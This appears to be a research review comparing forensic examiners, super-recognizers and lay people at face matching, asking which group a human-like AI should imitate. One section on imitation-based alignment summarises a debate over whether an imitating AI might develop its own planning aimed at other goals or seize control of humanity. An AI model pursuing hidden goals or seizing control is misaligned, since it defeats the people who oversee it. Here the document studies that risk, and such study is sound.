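# Which humans a human-like AI should match when experts and lay people differ

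## The people, the task and the ways a machine can match them

Face matching means deciding whether two images show the same person. Border officers compare travellers with their passport photos, and police compare suspects with frames from security cameras. Computers now do much of this work. Engineers can train a computer to get identities right or to judge faces as people do. Anyone who wants the second kind has to decide which people it should resemble, because people differ in how they inspect a face, how often they go wrong and which mistakes they make. The same problem comes up wherever an AI learns from human judgment. Faces are a convenient place to study it because a pair of photographs has a correct answer, which moral questions, for example, may not have.

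In an imaginary case, a passport photograph and a shop camera picture taken eight years later show two different men who look rather alike. A forensic examiner compares the ears, nose, jaw and skin marks one at a time, finds the shop picture too blurred, and reports that the evidence supports neither answer. A super-recognizer, someone with an exceptional natural ability to recognize faces, looks briefly and reports with full confidence that this is one man. A lay person looks mostly at the eyes, hesitates, and guesses that the men are different. Dunn, Miellet and White (2024), in *Information sampling differences supporting superior face identity processing ability*, tracked eye movements and found that lay people do spend more time looking at the eyes than either group of experts. Only the lay person is right about this pair, partly by luck, and the super-recognizer would do better on most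 other pairs. The examiner gave no answer, which may be the most sensible response to a blurred photograph, so it is not obvious which of the three a machine should copy.

### The three groups

A forensic examiner is a professional trained to compare face images feature by feature, often for police or courts. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, counted people as examiners if they compared faces one-to-one as part of their profession. The three examiners in the eye-movement study worked at the Australian Passport Office. They had been in the role for 19 months to 5.5 years and had received mentoring at work and several training sessions.

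Super-recognizers owe their skill to natural ability and are identified through tests. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023) describes them as the upper tail of a continuous range of ability that appears to be strongly heritable. That range has no natural cut-off, and *Selecting police super-recognisers* (Dunn, Towler and colleagues, 2023) notes that researchers have not agreed on one. According to *When two fields collide* (Bate, Portch and Mestry, 2021), this is partly because neuropsychologists want to understand the whole range of ability, while forensic researchers want to know whom the police should employ. Towler and colleagues screened 1,600 people for most of their sample and kept those who scored at least two standard deviations above average on each of three tests. Dunn, Miellet and White required a mean score more than 1.7 standard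 deviations above average across three tests. Someone who scored far above average on two tests but just missed two standard deviations on the third could meet the second standard and not the first, so an instruction to imitate super-recognizers still leaves some choice about whom to imitate.

A lay person, or novice, has ordinary face recognition ability and no training in comparing faces. Police officers can be novices too. The novices in the study by Towler and colleagues were 41 psychology students and 65 London police officers with no experience of comparing face images. A person can also belong to two groups at once, because a super-recognizer can train as an examiner. Hahn and colleagues kept the groups apart by excluding super-recognizers with forensic training.

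### Ratings, errors and response bias

Researchers usually ask for a rating because an answer of "same" or "different" doesn't show how sure the judge was. Hahn and colleagues used a seven-point scale. A rating of +3 means the observations strongly support the conclusion that the images show the same person, −3 means they strongly support the conclusion that the images show different people, and 0 means they support neither. The distance from zero measures confidence. The test had 12 same-person pairs and 8 different-person pairs, an uneven split that prevented participants from working out answers by elimination. Towler and colleagues used a similar scale from −5 to 5, with "inconclusive" in the middle.

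A judge can mistake two different people for the same person, which is a false match, or mistake one person for two different people, which is a miss. The consequences depend on the setting. A false match in court can help convict an innocent person, while a miss at a border can let a wanted person through.

Response bias is a leaning towards one answer whatever the evidence. Suppose Anna and Ben each judge 100 same-person pairs and 100 different-person pairs. Anna answers "same person" to 90 of the same-person pairs and to 40 of the different-person pairs. Ben gives that answer to 60 and to 10. Both get 150 pairs right out of 200, but Anna makes 40 false matches and 10 misses, and Ben makes 10 false matches and 40 misses. Psychologists put a number on the leaning with a quantity called the criterion:

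c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here H is the share of same-person pairs that the judge calls "same person", F is the share of different-person pairs that the judge calls "same person", and z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. A criterion of zero is neutral. Anna's is about −0.5, a lean towards "same person", and Ben's is about +0.5. Towler and colleagues found a lean like Anna's in super-recognizers but not in examiners.

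The usual score for accuracy in this field, AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), leaves the leaning out. It is the chance that a randomly chosen same-person pair gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Say a judge rates three same-person pairs 5, 4 and 2, and three different-person pairs 3, 1 and 1, where a higher number means more alike. Comparing every same-person pair with every different-person pair takes nine comparisons. The 5 and the 4 each beat all three of their rivals. The 2 beats both 1s and loses to the 3. That makes 8 wins in 9, or an AUC of 0.89. (A tie would count as half a win.)

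If the same judge added a point to every rating, all nine comparisons would come out as before and the AUC would stay at 0.89, but the judge would call more pairs "same person" at any fixed cut-off. This makes AUC useful for comparing people with computers, whose scores run on a different scale, and Towler and colleagues chose it for that purpose. But two judges with the same AUC can differ greatly in the errors that matter to a court. Short tests also add some noise to the AUC. In the test that Towler and colleagues gave, which had 13 same-person and 7 different-person pairs, rating one different-person pair above everything else lowers a person's AUC by 0.14.

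### How a network compares two faces

A face recognition network is a deep neural network that turns a face image into a list of numbers, so that software can compare two faces by comparing their lists. The software first finds the face, crops it and lines up the eyes, nose and mouth. In the set-up used for *UFPR-PEs* (2026), a Brazilian test collection, the crop measures 112 by 112 pixels and the network turns it into 512 numbers. The software then computes the cosine similarity of two lists, which treats each list as an arrow and measures how nearly the arrows point the same way. For example, the two-number lists (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) score 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1, while (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) score 0.

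An operator then sets a threshold, and the system reports a match for any score above it. A higher threshold gives fewer false matches and more misses, so the operator's choice determines the network's response bias. Kim, Jain and Liu (2025) explain in *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* that the network blends every visible cue, from scars to expression to age, so it is difficult to tell which of them produced a given match.

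Training determines which faces end up close together. Kim and colleagues describe two main methods. FaceNet, an influential early network, learned from sets of three photographs, two of one person and one of somebody else. Training adjusted the network until the two photographs of the same person were closer together than the mismatched ones by a fixed margin. ArcFace, a later method, gives each person in the training data a direction and pulls all of that person's photographs towards it. It deliberately makes the task harder by adding a fixed angle m to the angle θ between a photograph and that person's direction. The training score is then s·cos(θ + m), where s is a scaling constant, and the error falls only when each person's photographs cluster tightly.

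Neither recipe uses human judgments of which faces look alike. Both train on identity, which is ground truth, meaning a correct answer that does not depend on anyone's judgment. The identity labels can still be wrong. WebFace42M holds more than 42 million images of 2 million people, and Kim and colleagues point out that collections of this kind get their labels from automatic grouping, not from people checking each image. Better cleaning can correct a wrong label, though, because there is a fact about who the image shows.

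A model can instead learn from human judgments. In *AlignFace*, Huang, Zhang and Lim (2026) started with photographs of 120 people and made two edited versions of each photograph. They showed 78 online participants an original with its two edits and asked which edit looked more like the original. The model trained on these choices reached 87 percent agreement with human judgments. Both edits came from the same photograph, so identity could not determine which choice was correct, and the only standard was what the participants picked. Huang and colleagues want such a model for cases where human perception is what counts. A privacy filter has failed if acquaintances still see a resemblance, even if an identity network classifies the faces as two different people.

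The participants were in effect lay people. Huang and colleagues also discarded cases in which 30 to 70 percent of participants chose the same face. That is a reasonable way to clean data, but it removes the divided cases, where the choice of participants matters most. A developer could instead collect ratings from forensic examiners on ordinary same-or-different pairs. These ratings would include "inconclusive", which identity labels never contain, as well as the examiners' mistakes.

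### Four ways to match a person

A machine may resemble a person in any of four respects, and success in one does not guarantee success in the others.

A machine can match a person by **giving the same answers**, reaching the same decision on each pair. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) calls this agreement in output "behavioral alignment."

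A machine matches a person's **errors and confidence** when it gets the same pairs wrong and gives ratings as firm or as hesitant as the person's. A machine can agree with a person often without doing this. If a lay person is right on 80 percent of pairs, a machine that never errs agrees with them on those pairs but shares none of their mistakes. For this reason, Muttenthaler and colleagues favour comparing errors item by item.

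A machine can match people by **ordering faces by similarity the same way they do**. This is representational alignment, the degree to which two judges' internal representations of a set of things agree. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, measure it as the share of questions of the form "is A closer to B than to C?" on which two judges agree. Three faces give three such questions, and twenty faces give 3,420. Another method is to have each judge rank pairs of faces from most to least alike, then correlate the rankings. Towler and colleagues used this method and found that networks and people disagree about which strangers resemble each other.

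A machine can match people by using **the same information**, so that the same parts or properties of the image drive both judgments. *Implementation-Independent Representation for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Humans in Processing Faces* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2021) tested this with reverse correlation, which adds random visual noise to a face many times and records which noise patterns influence the answer. It found that people and VGG-Face, a network trained to identify faces, relied on similar information to tell men from women, mostly coarse patterns of light and dark. This is encouraging because nobody had trained the network to use the information people use, but the result may not carry over to matching identities.

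An invented example shows that a machine can match a person in some of these respects but not others. One person and three machines rate four pairs from −3 to +3, and any rating above zero counts as "same person".

| Pair | Truth | Person | Machine A | Machine B | Machine C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same person | +3 | +1 | +1 | +3 |
| 2 | Same person | +1 | +3 | −2 | +1 |
| 3 | Different people | +2 | +2 | −1 | +2 |
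| 4 | Different people | −3 | −1 | −3 | −3 |

All four have an AUC of 0.75. Machine A gives the same answer as the person on every pair, including the false match on pair 3, but it ranks pair 2 as the most alike where the person ranks pair 1, and its ratings are confident where the person is hesitant. Machine B ranks the pairs exactly as the person does (1, 3, 2, 4), but its ratings are lower on the scale, so it avoids the person's false match on pair 3 and misses the true match on pair 2.

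Machine C reproduces every rating, but it could be relying on the hairline while the person relied on the nose and ears. In that case, if the man in pair 1 got a haircut, the person would still give him +3, but the machine might give him −2. The four pairs of ratings could not reveal this difference. Muttenthaler and colleagues compare such cases to sorting programs, which can follow different steps and still produce the same sorted list. They add that different outputs do imply an internal difference.

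The description "human-like" is incomplete unless it specifies which people the machine should match and in what respect. The designer of a privacy filter probably wants a machine that orders faces as a lay person would. A court would have more use for a machine that is as cautious as an examiner, and might not care whether it orders faces as the examiner does.

### Why alignment theory needs an imitation target

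Alignment by imitation means training an AI to reproduce human judgments, or human ways of judging, so that it behaves acceptably. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike and colleagues (2018) state the basic idea that an agent should be aligned if it imitates aligned human behavior well enough. One attraction of this approach is that nobody has to define acceptable behavior in advance.

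Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. A machine that seized control and allowed extinction would therefore be a very poor imitation of any human, so they argue that training for close imitation pushes away from that outcome. Krueger (2019) had objected in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that human decisions come from planning, so a competent imitator should develop its own planning process, which might pursue something other than faithful imitation. Cohen and Hutter reject this objection and five others. The dispute is about what happens inside a machine whose answers look human, so a record of matching answers cannot settle it.

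The argument about extinction works with almost any human as the model, since nearly everyone would pass, but most judgments are more demanding. For a machine that decides whether two photographs show the same man, "match a human" is too vague. The designer needs an imitation target, meaning the particular people whose judgments or strategy the machine should reproduce.

Existing proposals name different targets. *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* (2023) concerns industrial robots that learn from expert demonstrations how to avoid injuring people. Hubinger and colleagues (2023) argue in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that imitation is safer because it aims only at the outputs of "safe humans", and they see no reason to expect an imitator to exceed the ability of the people it copies. Bengio and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*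 that imitation need not hold a system to human level, because developers train AI on almost all written text rather than on a single human. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe the leading language models of the time as systems that further training improves while keeping them close to a model that only predicts. On that description, the default target is whoever wrote the text, including both experts and lay people, and nobody selected them for good judgment.

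Muttenthaler and colleagues call it "paramount" to consider which humans a system should align towards, but they leave the choice open. Leike and colleagues come closer to an answer by noting that non-experts can often give feedback on a machine's behavior, while only experts on the task can provide demonstrations for it to imitate. They also discuss training a model on an expert's reasoning step by step, including steps the expert would normally leave unspoken. Their hope that such a model would be aligned depends on a prior belief that the expert's reasoning is aligned with the user, since imitation cannot correct reasoning that is misaligned.

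## Whether experts and lay people use different facial information

There is fairly good evidence that experts look at faces differently from lay people, and that examiners need more time to compare faces than super-recognizers do. The evidence that the groups differ in which faces they think look alike is much weaker. If everyone inspected faces in the same way and experts were just more reliable, it would matter much less whom an AI imitates, because a developer could copy anyone's strategy and deal with the mistakes separately.

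### Where people look

The most direct comparison is a 2024 eye-movement study by Dunn and colleagues, because all three groups did the same task. Forty super-recognizers, three examiners and 35 students decided whether two Australian passport photographs showed the same person. The pairs were difficult. Photographs of the same person were about ten years apart, and for the different-person pairs, face recognition software had searched a database of 20,000 people for the closest lookalike. Participants viewed 48 pairs for up to 20 seconds each.

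Participants saw both faces in full in half of the trials, and through a window that moved with their gaze in the other half. The window preserved about 24 percent of the information in the face at any moment, just enough to show one whole feature. A mask covered the rest and showed a stencil outline of the features so that participants knew where to look next.

Both expert groups were more accurate than the students, super-recognizers by 1.85 standard deviations and examiners by 2.77. The window made everyone less accurate, especially on same-person pairs, and the size of the drop did not differ significantly between groups. The similar drops are hard to interpret, because the students were close to chance when they used the window and could not have dropped much further.

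The experts looked at the eyes less than the students did and spread their gaze more widely across the face. Dunn and colleagues measured the spread with the Gini coefficient, which is close to 1 if nearly all the looking time goes to one small area and 0 if it is spread evenly. People who look for longer tend to cover more of a face, so the analysis adjusted for response time. When the whole face was visible, super-recognizers still spread their gaze more widely than students did. The estimated difference between examiners and students was larger, and Dunn and colleagues report it as significant, but its 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.052 to 0.001, which just includes zero. When participants viewed the face through the window, the adjusted differences between groups were no longer significant.

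The two kinds of expert differed at the start of a trial, when examiners looked at the eyes significantly less than the other groups did in their first three fixations (the pauses between jumps of the gaze). Super-recognizers began much as the students did and spread their gaze out later. Dunn and colleagues think the examiners probably looked away from the eyes early because their training encourages them to work through features systematically and to check useful ones such as the ears.

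This is plausible, but it rests on three people from one office, who may share a local routine. The gap in accuracy between super-recognizers and examiners was 0.97 standard deviations, which would normally count as large, but it was not statistically significant. With such a small sample, the two groups may or may not be equally accurate. The finding about super-recognizers is better supported. It comes from 40 people and agrees with a 2022 experiment by some of the same researchers, in which super-recognizers also spread their gaze more widely while memorizing faces.

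### What the extra looking is worth

Dunn, Varela and colleagues (2025), in *Super-recognizers sample visual information of superior computational value for facial recognition*, tested whether looking in more places improves accuracy. They used gaze recordings from the 2022 experiment to give face recognition networks only the parts of each face that people had looked at. In that experiment, 37 super-recognizers and 68 typical viewers studied each face for five seconds, sometimes seeing all of it and sometimes seeing between 12 and 60 percent of it through a window.

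The researchers first reconstructed what had reached each viewer's retina. Human vision is sharp only near the point of fixation, so they kept each photograph sharp where the person had looked and reduced the detail with distance from the nearest fixation. They combined all the fixations on a face into one partly blurred picture per trial, 11,054 in total. For each picture, they made a control from the same number of randomly placed fixations and checked that random and human fixations landed on the main regions of the face equally often.

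Nine networks then compared every reconstructed picture with two complete photographs, one of the same person with a different expression and one of a different person of similar age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers scored the networks by AUC. Since each network processed all the pictures the same way, any difference in score had to come from where the viewers had looked.

The networks did better with typical viewers' fixations than with random ones, and better still with super-recognizers' fixations. The odds ratio for super-recognizers over typical viewers was 1.21, which would raise an AUC of, for example, 0.80 to about 0.83. The confidence interval ran from 1, meaning no advantage, to 1.48. The result was significant on a one-tailed test, which can detect a difference only in the expected direction, but would have narrowly missed the usual threshold on a two-tailed test.

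Super-recognizers look at more of the face, so their pictures contain more information. A second analysis therefore controlled for the share of the original photograph that each picture preserved. Their advantage remained, with a ratio of 1.04 (interval 1.01 to 1.06), which would raise a score of 0.80 to about 0.806 on the same scale. The first analysis scored whole sets of comparisons and the second scored single ones, so we can't tell from the drop from 1.21 to 1.04 how much of the advantage came from having more information. Super-recognizers seem to choose slightly better places to look, but the benefit is very small.

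The analysis treated networks and image trials as random effects, but not individual viewers, so the narrow interval around 1.04 is a weaker guide than it appears to whether another 37 super-recognizers would show the same advantage. The method also measures what a network can extract from a picture, which may include an ear that the viewer looked at but didn't use. The study included no examiners, so it can't show whether their early turn away from the eyes gives them better information.

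### How fast each group can compare

Towler and colleagues had seven super-recognizers judge 84 pairs of faces twice, first with two seconds to view each pair and then with 30. They compared these scores with those an earlier study had collected from 27 examiners and 32 students. After two seconds, the super-recognizers did much better than both groups, and the examiners did no better than the students. With 30 seconds, the examiners beat the students, but the super-recognizers still had the highest average.

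These seven people are a small sample, and they had approached the laboratory because they believed they were exceptional. The longer test also gave everyone a second look at the same pairs, but that should have helped the students too, so it does not easily explain why only the examiners improved relative to them.

The same contrast appeared in a forensic proficiency test of 20 pairs, on which the two groups were about equally accurate. Super-recognizers reported spending an average of 1.1 hours on the test, or about 3 minutes per pair, while examiners reported 8.7 hours, or about 26 minutes per pair. Some of that difference may come from office procedure, since the examiners could use their organizations' usual tools and methods.

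In the passport study, by contrast, super-recognizers took significantly longer than the students, and about as long as the examiners. Both results can be true because the two studies measured different things. Towler and colleagues fixed the viewing time and measured accuracy, while Dunn and colleagues let people decide when to stop. Someone who could answer well after two seconds may still prefer to keep looking, especially when the photographs are ten years apart and the strangers are close lookalikes.

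The participants also differed in ways unrelated to strategy. The super-recognizers were volunteers with an average age of 38 who may have wanted to live up to their reputation. The students averaged 19 and were earning course credit. Age and motivation could both have made the super-recognizers slower, and the study cannot separate these explanations.

Another experiment suggests that super-recognizers can answer quickly but choose to slow down when the decision is hard. In *Face Feature Change Detection Ability in Developmental Prosopagnosia and Super-Recognisers*, Davies-Thompson, Morgan and colleagues (2024) showed people two faces, one after the other, for 0.4 seconds each. The second face was the same, a different face, or the same face with only the eyes, nose or mouth changed. When the face was repeated, super-recognizers were right 97 percent of the time and answered faster than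 anyone else. When a single feature had changed, which was harder to notice, they tended to take longer than the lay people.

Towler and colleagues found that super-recognizers already had a lead at two seconds, while examiners gained theirs later. If accuracy depended mainly on where people looked, the order should have been the reverse, because examiners' gaze differed from the students' from the first fixations and super-recognizers' gaze differed only later. This comparison is tentative, since the two studies used different people and images, and two seconds leaves time for more than three fixations. But it suggests that much of a super-recognizer's skill lies in how they process what they look at.

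### Whole faces or separate features

Psychologists often explain expertise with faces by holistic processing, which means seeing a face as a single pattern rather than a collection of parts. In a related account, Towler and colleagues propose that super-recognizers judge strangers with the fast, automatic system people normally use to recognize acquaintances, while examiners deliberately bypass that system and compare one feature at a time. A developer who accepted this account would have two strategies to choose from.

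The gaze-controlled window tested this idea, because it should impair a judge who depends on seeing the whole face at once more than one who compares features. It did not detectably impair super-recognizers as a group more than examiners, and super-recognizers who did well with the window also tended to do well in full view (a correlation of 0.38). Dunn and colleagues conclude that super-recognizers are also very good at processing features, and that holistic perception plays a limited role in their skill. The study had only three examiners, so it could have missed a moderate difference between the groups.

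The window slowed the examiners by 10.4 seconds compared with full view, more than it slowed super-recognizers (5.3 seconds) or students (4.8 seconds). This is odd on a simple version of the theory, because people who already compare faces feature by feature should be slowed least. Perhaps the examiners still went through all their usual checks, and each check took longer when they could see only one feature at a time.

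Some super-recognizers may depend on a wide view. Seven of the 40 fell to chance when they used the window, while others did almost as well as before. Dunn and colleagues suggest that if such differences are stable, there may be several ways to achieve high accuracy. But each person judged only 24 pairs through the window, so a few of the low scores could be bad luck, and a repeat test would be needed to find out.

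The seven super-recognizers whom Towler and colleagues tested in the laboratory also beat ordinary participants at matching fingerprints and the faces of chimpanzees and monkeys. Their average lead was 0.88 standard deviations on the tests without human faces, compared with 2.97 on the face tests. A system for recognizing acquaintances is unlikely to help with fingerprints, so part of their skill seems to be a general ability to compare images.

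Dunn and colleagues accept that people may build up an impression of the whole face from a series of small samples, which a defender of holistic processing could count as holistic. But by that definition, an examiner who studies the ears, nose and jaw in turn might also be processing the face holistically, and the term would no longer distinguish examiners from super-recognizers. The evidence supports the narrower claim that examiners need time for a deliberate comparison and super-recognizers can do well without it. It does not show that most super-recognizers depend on seeing the whole face at once.

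### Which features matter

The main evidence against experts and lay people using different strategies comes from experiments that change parts of a face. Earlier work had found that a face looks like somebody else when critical features are replaced, namely the hair, lip thickness, eye color, eye shape and eyebrow thickness. Replacing non-critical features, such as the distance between the eyes, the size of the nose and mouth, the proportions of the face and skin color, does not have this effect. Abudarham, Bate and colleagues (2021), in *Developmental prosopagnosics and super recognizers rely on the same facial features*, asked whether this division holds for people at both ends of the range of face recognition ability.

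In the first study, 33 super-recognizers and 36 lay people tried to name ten male celebrities from altered photographs. Everyone first saw the faces with five features replaced, then with four, and so on down to the originals. Some participants saw only critical changes and the others only non-critical ones. Critical changes impaired recognition far more than non-critical ones in both groups, and with four or five critical changes almost nobody could recognize the faces. Super-recognizers did better than lay people with two or three critical changes and with four or five non-critical ones.

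In the second study, which was closer to face matching, participants saw two faces side by side and rated on a six-point scale whether they showed the same person. The participants included 20 super-recognizers, 27 lay people and 19 people with developmental prosopagnosia, a lifelong difficulty in recognizing faces. All three groups rated faces with critical changes as more different than faces with non-critical changes, and super-recognizers' ratings did not differ significantly from lay people's. Abudarham and colleagues conclude that people at every level of ability rely on the same information. If so, super-recognizers would just be better at using it, and a machine would gain little from copying their strategy instead of lay people's.

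The method does not fully support the conclusion, because the experiment changed the critical features together. If one person relied mainly on lips and another mainly on eyebrows, both would think a face with new lips and new eyebrows was someone else's, and the experiment would count them as using the same features. It also did not measure the order in which people inspect a face, and it included no examiners.

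Everyone may also depend on these features simply because they are reliable. Lip thickness looks much the same when a head turns, but the apparent distance between the eyes changes. Rosemblaum, Guy and colleagues (2025), in *Concurrent emergence of view invariance, sensitivity to critical features*, used only identity labels to train a network on 64 sets of photographs, with between 2 and 1,000 people in a set and between 1 and 300 photographs of each. With more people and more photographs of each, the network became better at identifying faces, better at recognizing them from different angles, and more sensitive to the critical features. Two judges can therefore come to depend on the same features because those features are useful, even if the judges reach their decisions differently.

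Studies of individual facial features have produced conflicting results. Tardif and colleagues (2019) used a technique called bubbles, which reveals small random patches of a face to find out which ones help people identify it. According to Abudarham and colleagues, better recognizers in that study relied more on the eyes, eyebrows and mouth. But the eye-tracking work suggests that super-recognizers look at the eyes less than lay people do. In Davies-Thompson and colleagues' experiment with briefly shown faces, super-recognizers were more accurate than lay people at noticing a changed nose, and perhaps slightly worse at noticing changed eyes.

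Davies-Thompson and colleagues interpret their results as showing a qualitatively different strategy, but the evidence is weak. Super-recognizers also took longer over the nose changes, and their advantage there disappeared when the analysis combined speed with accuracy. Only their advantage on repeated faces remained significant, and it might partly reflect a tendency to answer "same", which the experiment could not measure because only a fifth of its trials repeated a face.

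Part of the disagreement may come from equating looking at a feature with using it. Someone who looks at the bridge of the nose can still see both eyes fairly clearly, and so may look at the eyes less but depend on them just as much. The most useful feature also varies from face to face, which an average over many faces doesn't show. Dunn and colleagues point out in the 2025 study that a crooked nose may settle one comparison and an unusual ear another. This variation would also explain why super-recognizers look at so much of the face, since they cannot know in advance which feature will be most useful.

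Super-recognizers also differ among themselves. In the experiment with briefly shown faces, most showed the usual pattern of noticing changes to the eyes better than changes to the nose, but some showed the reverse. The review *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification* describes a study in which four of seven super-recognizers beat ordinary participants at face matching, and only one of those four also beat them at remembering faces. "The super-recognizer strategy" may therefore be an average that describes few individuals well. A developer who wanted an AI to imitate super-recognizers would have to choose between copying one person and combining several who may work differently.

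### How alike the faces look to each group

People who use different strategies may still agree about which pairs look most alike. Towler and colleagues checked this by correlating the experts' rankings of the pairs in the proficiency test. The correlation is 1 when two judges put the pairs in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when they are reversed. Between super-recognizers and examiners, it averaged 0.25 for same-person pairs and 0.37 for different-person pairs. For comparison, the orders A, B, C, D and A, C, D, B have a correlation of 0.4.

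Towler and colleagues take this as a sign that the experts converge on similar representations of faces. That seems too strong for same-person pairs, because the examiners' ratings agreed more closely with the networks' scores (0.40) than with the super-recognizers' ratings. The claim is more convincing for different-person pairs, where the two expert groups' ratings correlated at 0.37 and each group's average correlation with the networks was about −0.2. Super-recognizers and examiners seem to share some sense of which strangers look alike that the networks' scores do not reflect.

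These correlations may understate the agreement, because only seven pairs showed different people and super-recognizers gave so many extreme ratings that their orderings contain many ties. It would be better to judge the correlations against how well members of the same group agree with each other. If two examiners typically reached only 0.4, then 0.37 between an examiner and a super-recognizer would be nearly as high as could be expected, but it would point to a real difference between the groups if two examiners typically reached 0.8.

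Similar rankings could still come from different features, as with the machine in the earlier example that judged by the hairline. Which expert group supplies the ratings may not matter much if a developer only wants a machine to rank strangers by resemblance as experts do. It would matter more if the machine were meant to inspect faces as an expert does, because the examiners looked away from the eyes within their first few fixations, while the super-recognizers started where lay people start.

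## How accurate each group is and what errors it makes

Examiners and super-recognizers are about equally accurate at matching faces, and both are much more accurate than lay people, but they make different mistakes. In an international test, super-recognizers sometimes said with great confidence that two different people were the same person, and examiners never did. A developer who chose which group an AI should imitate by accuracy alone would miss this difference, which could affect whether the AI's results are fit to use as evidence in court.

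### Accuracy

Towler and colleagues used the 2018 version of a proficiency test that the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes runs every year to check that practitioners are competent. It had 20 difficult pairs of photographs. The photographs came from ordinary cameras, phones, webcams and photo booths, and the organizers sent some through WhatsApp or scanned them from paper to imitate real casework. In 17 of the pairs, the two photographs were taken at least two years apart.

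Sixteen examiners answered on their own, and 19 forensic laboratories each submitted one joint set of answers from a team of two to seven people. Towler and colleagues then gave the same test to super-recognizers, novices and ten open-source face recognition networks.

| Group | Number tested | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic laboratories | 19 | 0.974 |
| Forensic examiners | 16 | 0.910 |
| Super-recognizers | 37 | 0.880 |
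| Face recognition networks | 10 | 0.876 |
| Novices | 106 | 0.762 |

Examiners, super-recognizers and networks did not differ significantly in accuracy. Towler and colleagues call them equivalent, which is a little too strong, because a moderate difference could easily go undetected with only 16 examiners. The examiners also spent about eight times as long on the test as the super-recognizers. The laboratories were significantly more accurate than every other group, probably in part because they combined several people's judgments.

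All the expert groups beat the novices by about one standard deviation or more. Some of the examiners' lead may be because they had two months and could use their usual software, while the novices took the test online in one session. But 18 of the super-recognizers also took the test online, and Towler and colleagues found that the format did not change the results.

The score for the networks is out of date. A network from 2015 did about as well as the median student, with an AUC of 0.68, and one from 2017 reached 0.96, slightly above the median examiner (*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018).

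The two expert groups rank differently on other tests. The first row below gives median AUCs from Phillips and colleagues, who tested 57 examiners, 13 super-recognizers and 31 students. The other two rows come from the small laboratory study by Towler and colleagues.

| Test | Examiners | Super-recognizers | Lay people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 difficult pairs, up to three months | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
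| 40 pairs showing face and body | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Finding a passport applicant among eight lookalikes, 18 seconds | 69% | 76% | 46% |

No difference between examiners and super-recognizers is statistically significant, including the 0.10 gap in the first row. The examiners did better when they had months, and the super-recognizers did better when they had 18 seconds, which fits the evidence that examiners need time to compare features. The first test may also have underrated super-recognizers. Ramon and Vowels criticize Phillips and colleagues in *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement* (2026) for accepting anyone as a super-recognizer who had scored above average on any one published test, a much looser standard than Towler and colleagues used.

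The passport task resembles the step after a police face recognition search, when a person has to pick the right face, if it is there, from a list of close lookalikes. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* reports an average error rate of around 30 percent for professional examiners on simulated searches, and notes that images from real crimes are usually worse than those in these studies. Examiners' judgments are therefore much less reliable to copy in this setting than the proficiency test suggests.

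Individuals also vary widely in accuracy. In the study by Phillips and colleagues, each expert group included at least one person who scored below the median student and at least one who made no errors. The researchers estimated the score that only the top 5 percent of students would exceed, and only 53 percent of examiners and 46 percent of super-recognizers exceeded it. Developers who want to train on expert judgments should probably test the experts first, because a job title or label does not guarantee high accuracy.

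Ramon and Vowels studied whether the label "super-recognizer" is useful in police work. They analyzed results from 270 Berlin police officers who took three laboratory tests and five tests built from real police images. The 68 officers who met the laboratory standard for super-recognizers did better on all five police tests, by 0.42 to 1.34 standard deviations. But some officers who missed the standard also did extremely well. The sample was far from typical, because the researchers invited almost 18,000 officers and used only those who completed every test. Ramon also helped develop the police tests.

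### Errors and confidence

In the proficiency test, the super-recognizers' average criterion was −1.08, a strong lean towards "same person", and the examiners' was −0.10, which is close to neutral. But the examiners' individual criteria varied a lot, with a standard deviation of roughly 1.7 implied by the effect size that Towler and colleagues report, about the same as for super-recognizers. Some of this variation is noise from a short test, but individual examiners may well lean one way or the other, and a machine trained on one of them might not be neutral.

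False matches with a rating of 4 or 5, the two highest levels of confidence, made up 31.8 percent of super-recognizers' errors. Examiners made no errors of this kind, and most of their mistakes had ratings near the middle of the scale. This is the most important difference between the groups for a court, because a judge or jury is likely to believe an expert who sounds certain.

The examiners made no confident false matches, but they had only 112 chances to make one, because sixteen examiners each saw seven different-person pairs. If those judgments were independent of each other, examiners with a true error rate of almost 3 percent could still make no errors in 112 attempts. Examiners may therefore sometimes make such errors, although the evidence shows that they make them less often than super-recognizers.

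Examiners also answered "inconclusive" much more often than super-recognizers did, in 9.1 percent of their answers (about 29 of 320) compared with about 2 of 740. They were more likely to give this answer on the pairs that super-recognizers tended to get wrong. Towler and colleagues interpret this as a deliberate strategy to avoid false matches. The drawback is that someone else must then settle the case or leave it open.

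Examiners may not see these pairs differently. The two groups ranked the pairs broadly similarly, so Towler and colleagues think the difference lies in how people turn an impression into a rating. Training is a plausible cause, since examiners know that a false match can lead to a wrongful conviction. Police work alone does not seem to be enough, because the super-recognizers who were police officers leaned towards "same person" even more than the civilians did, though there were only seven of these officers. Towler and colleagues say researchers still need to establish whether training can make super-recognizers more cautious.

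Hahn and colleagues found a similar difference in confidence when they reanalyzed the ratings that Phillips and colleagues had collected. Examiners most often chose +2 for same-person pairs and −2 for different-person pairs. Super-recognizers most often chose the ends of the scale, +3 and −3, and avoided the midpoint.

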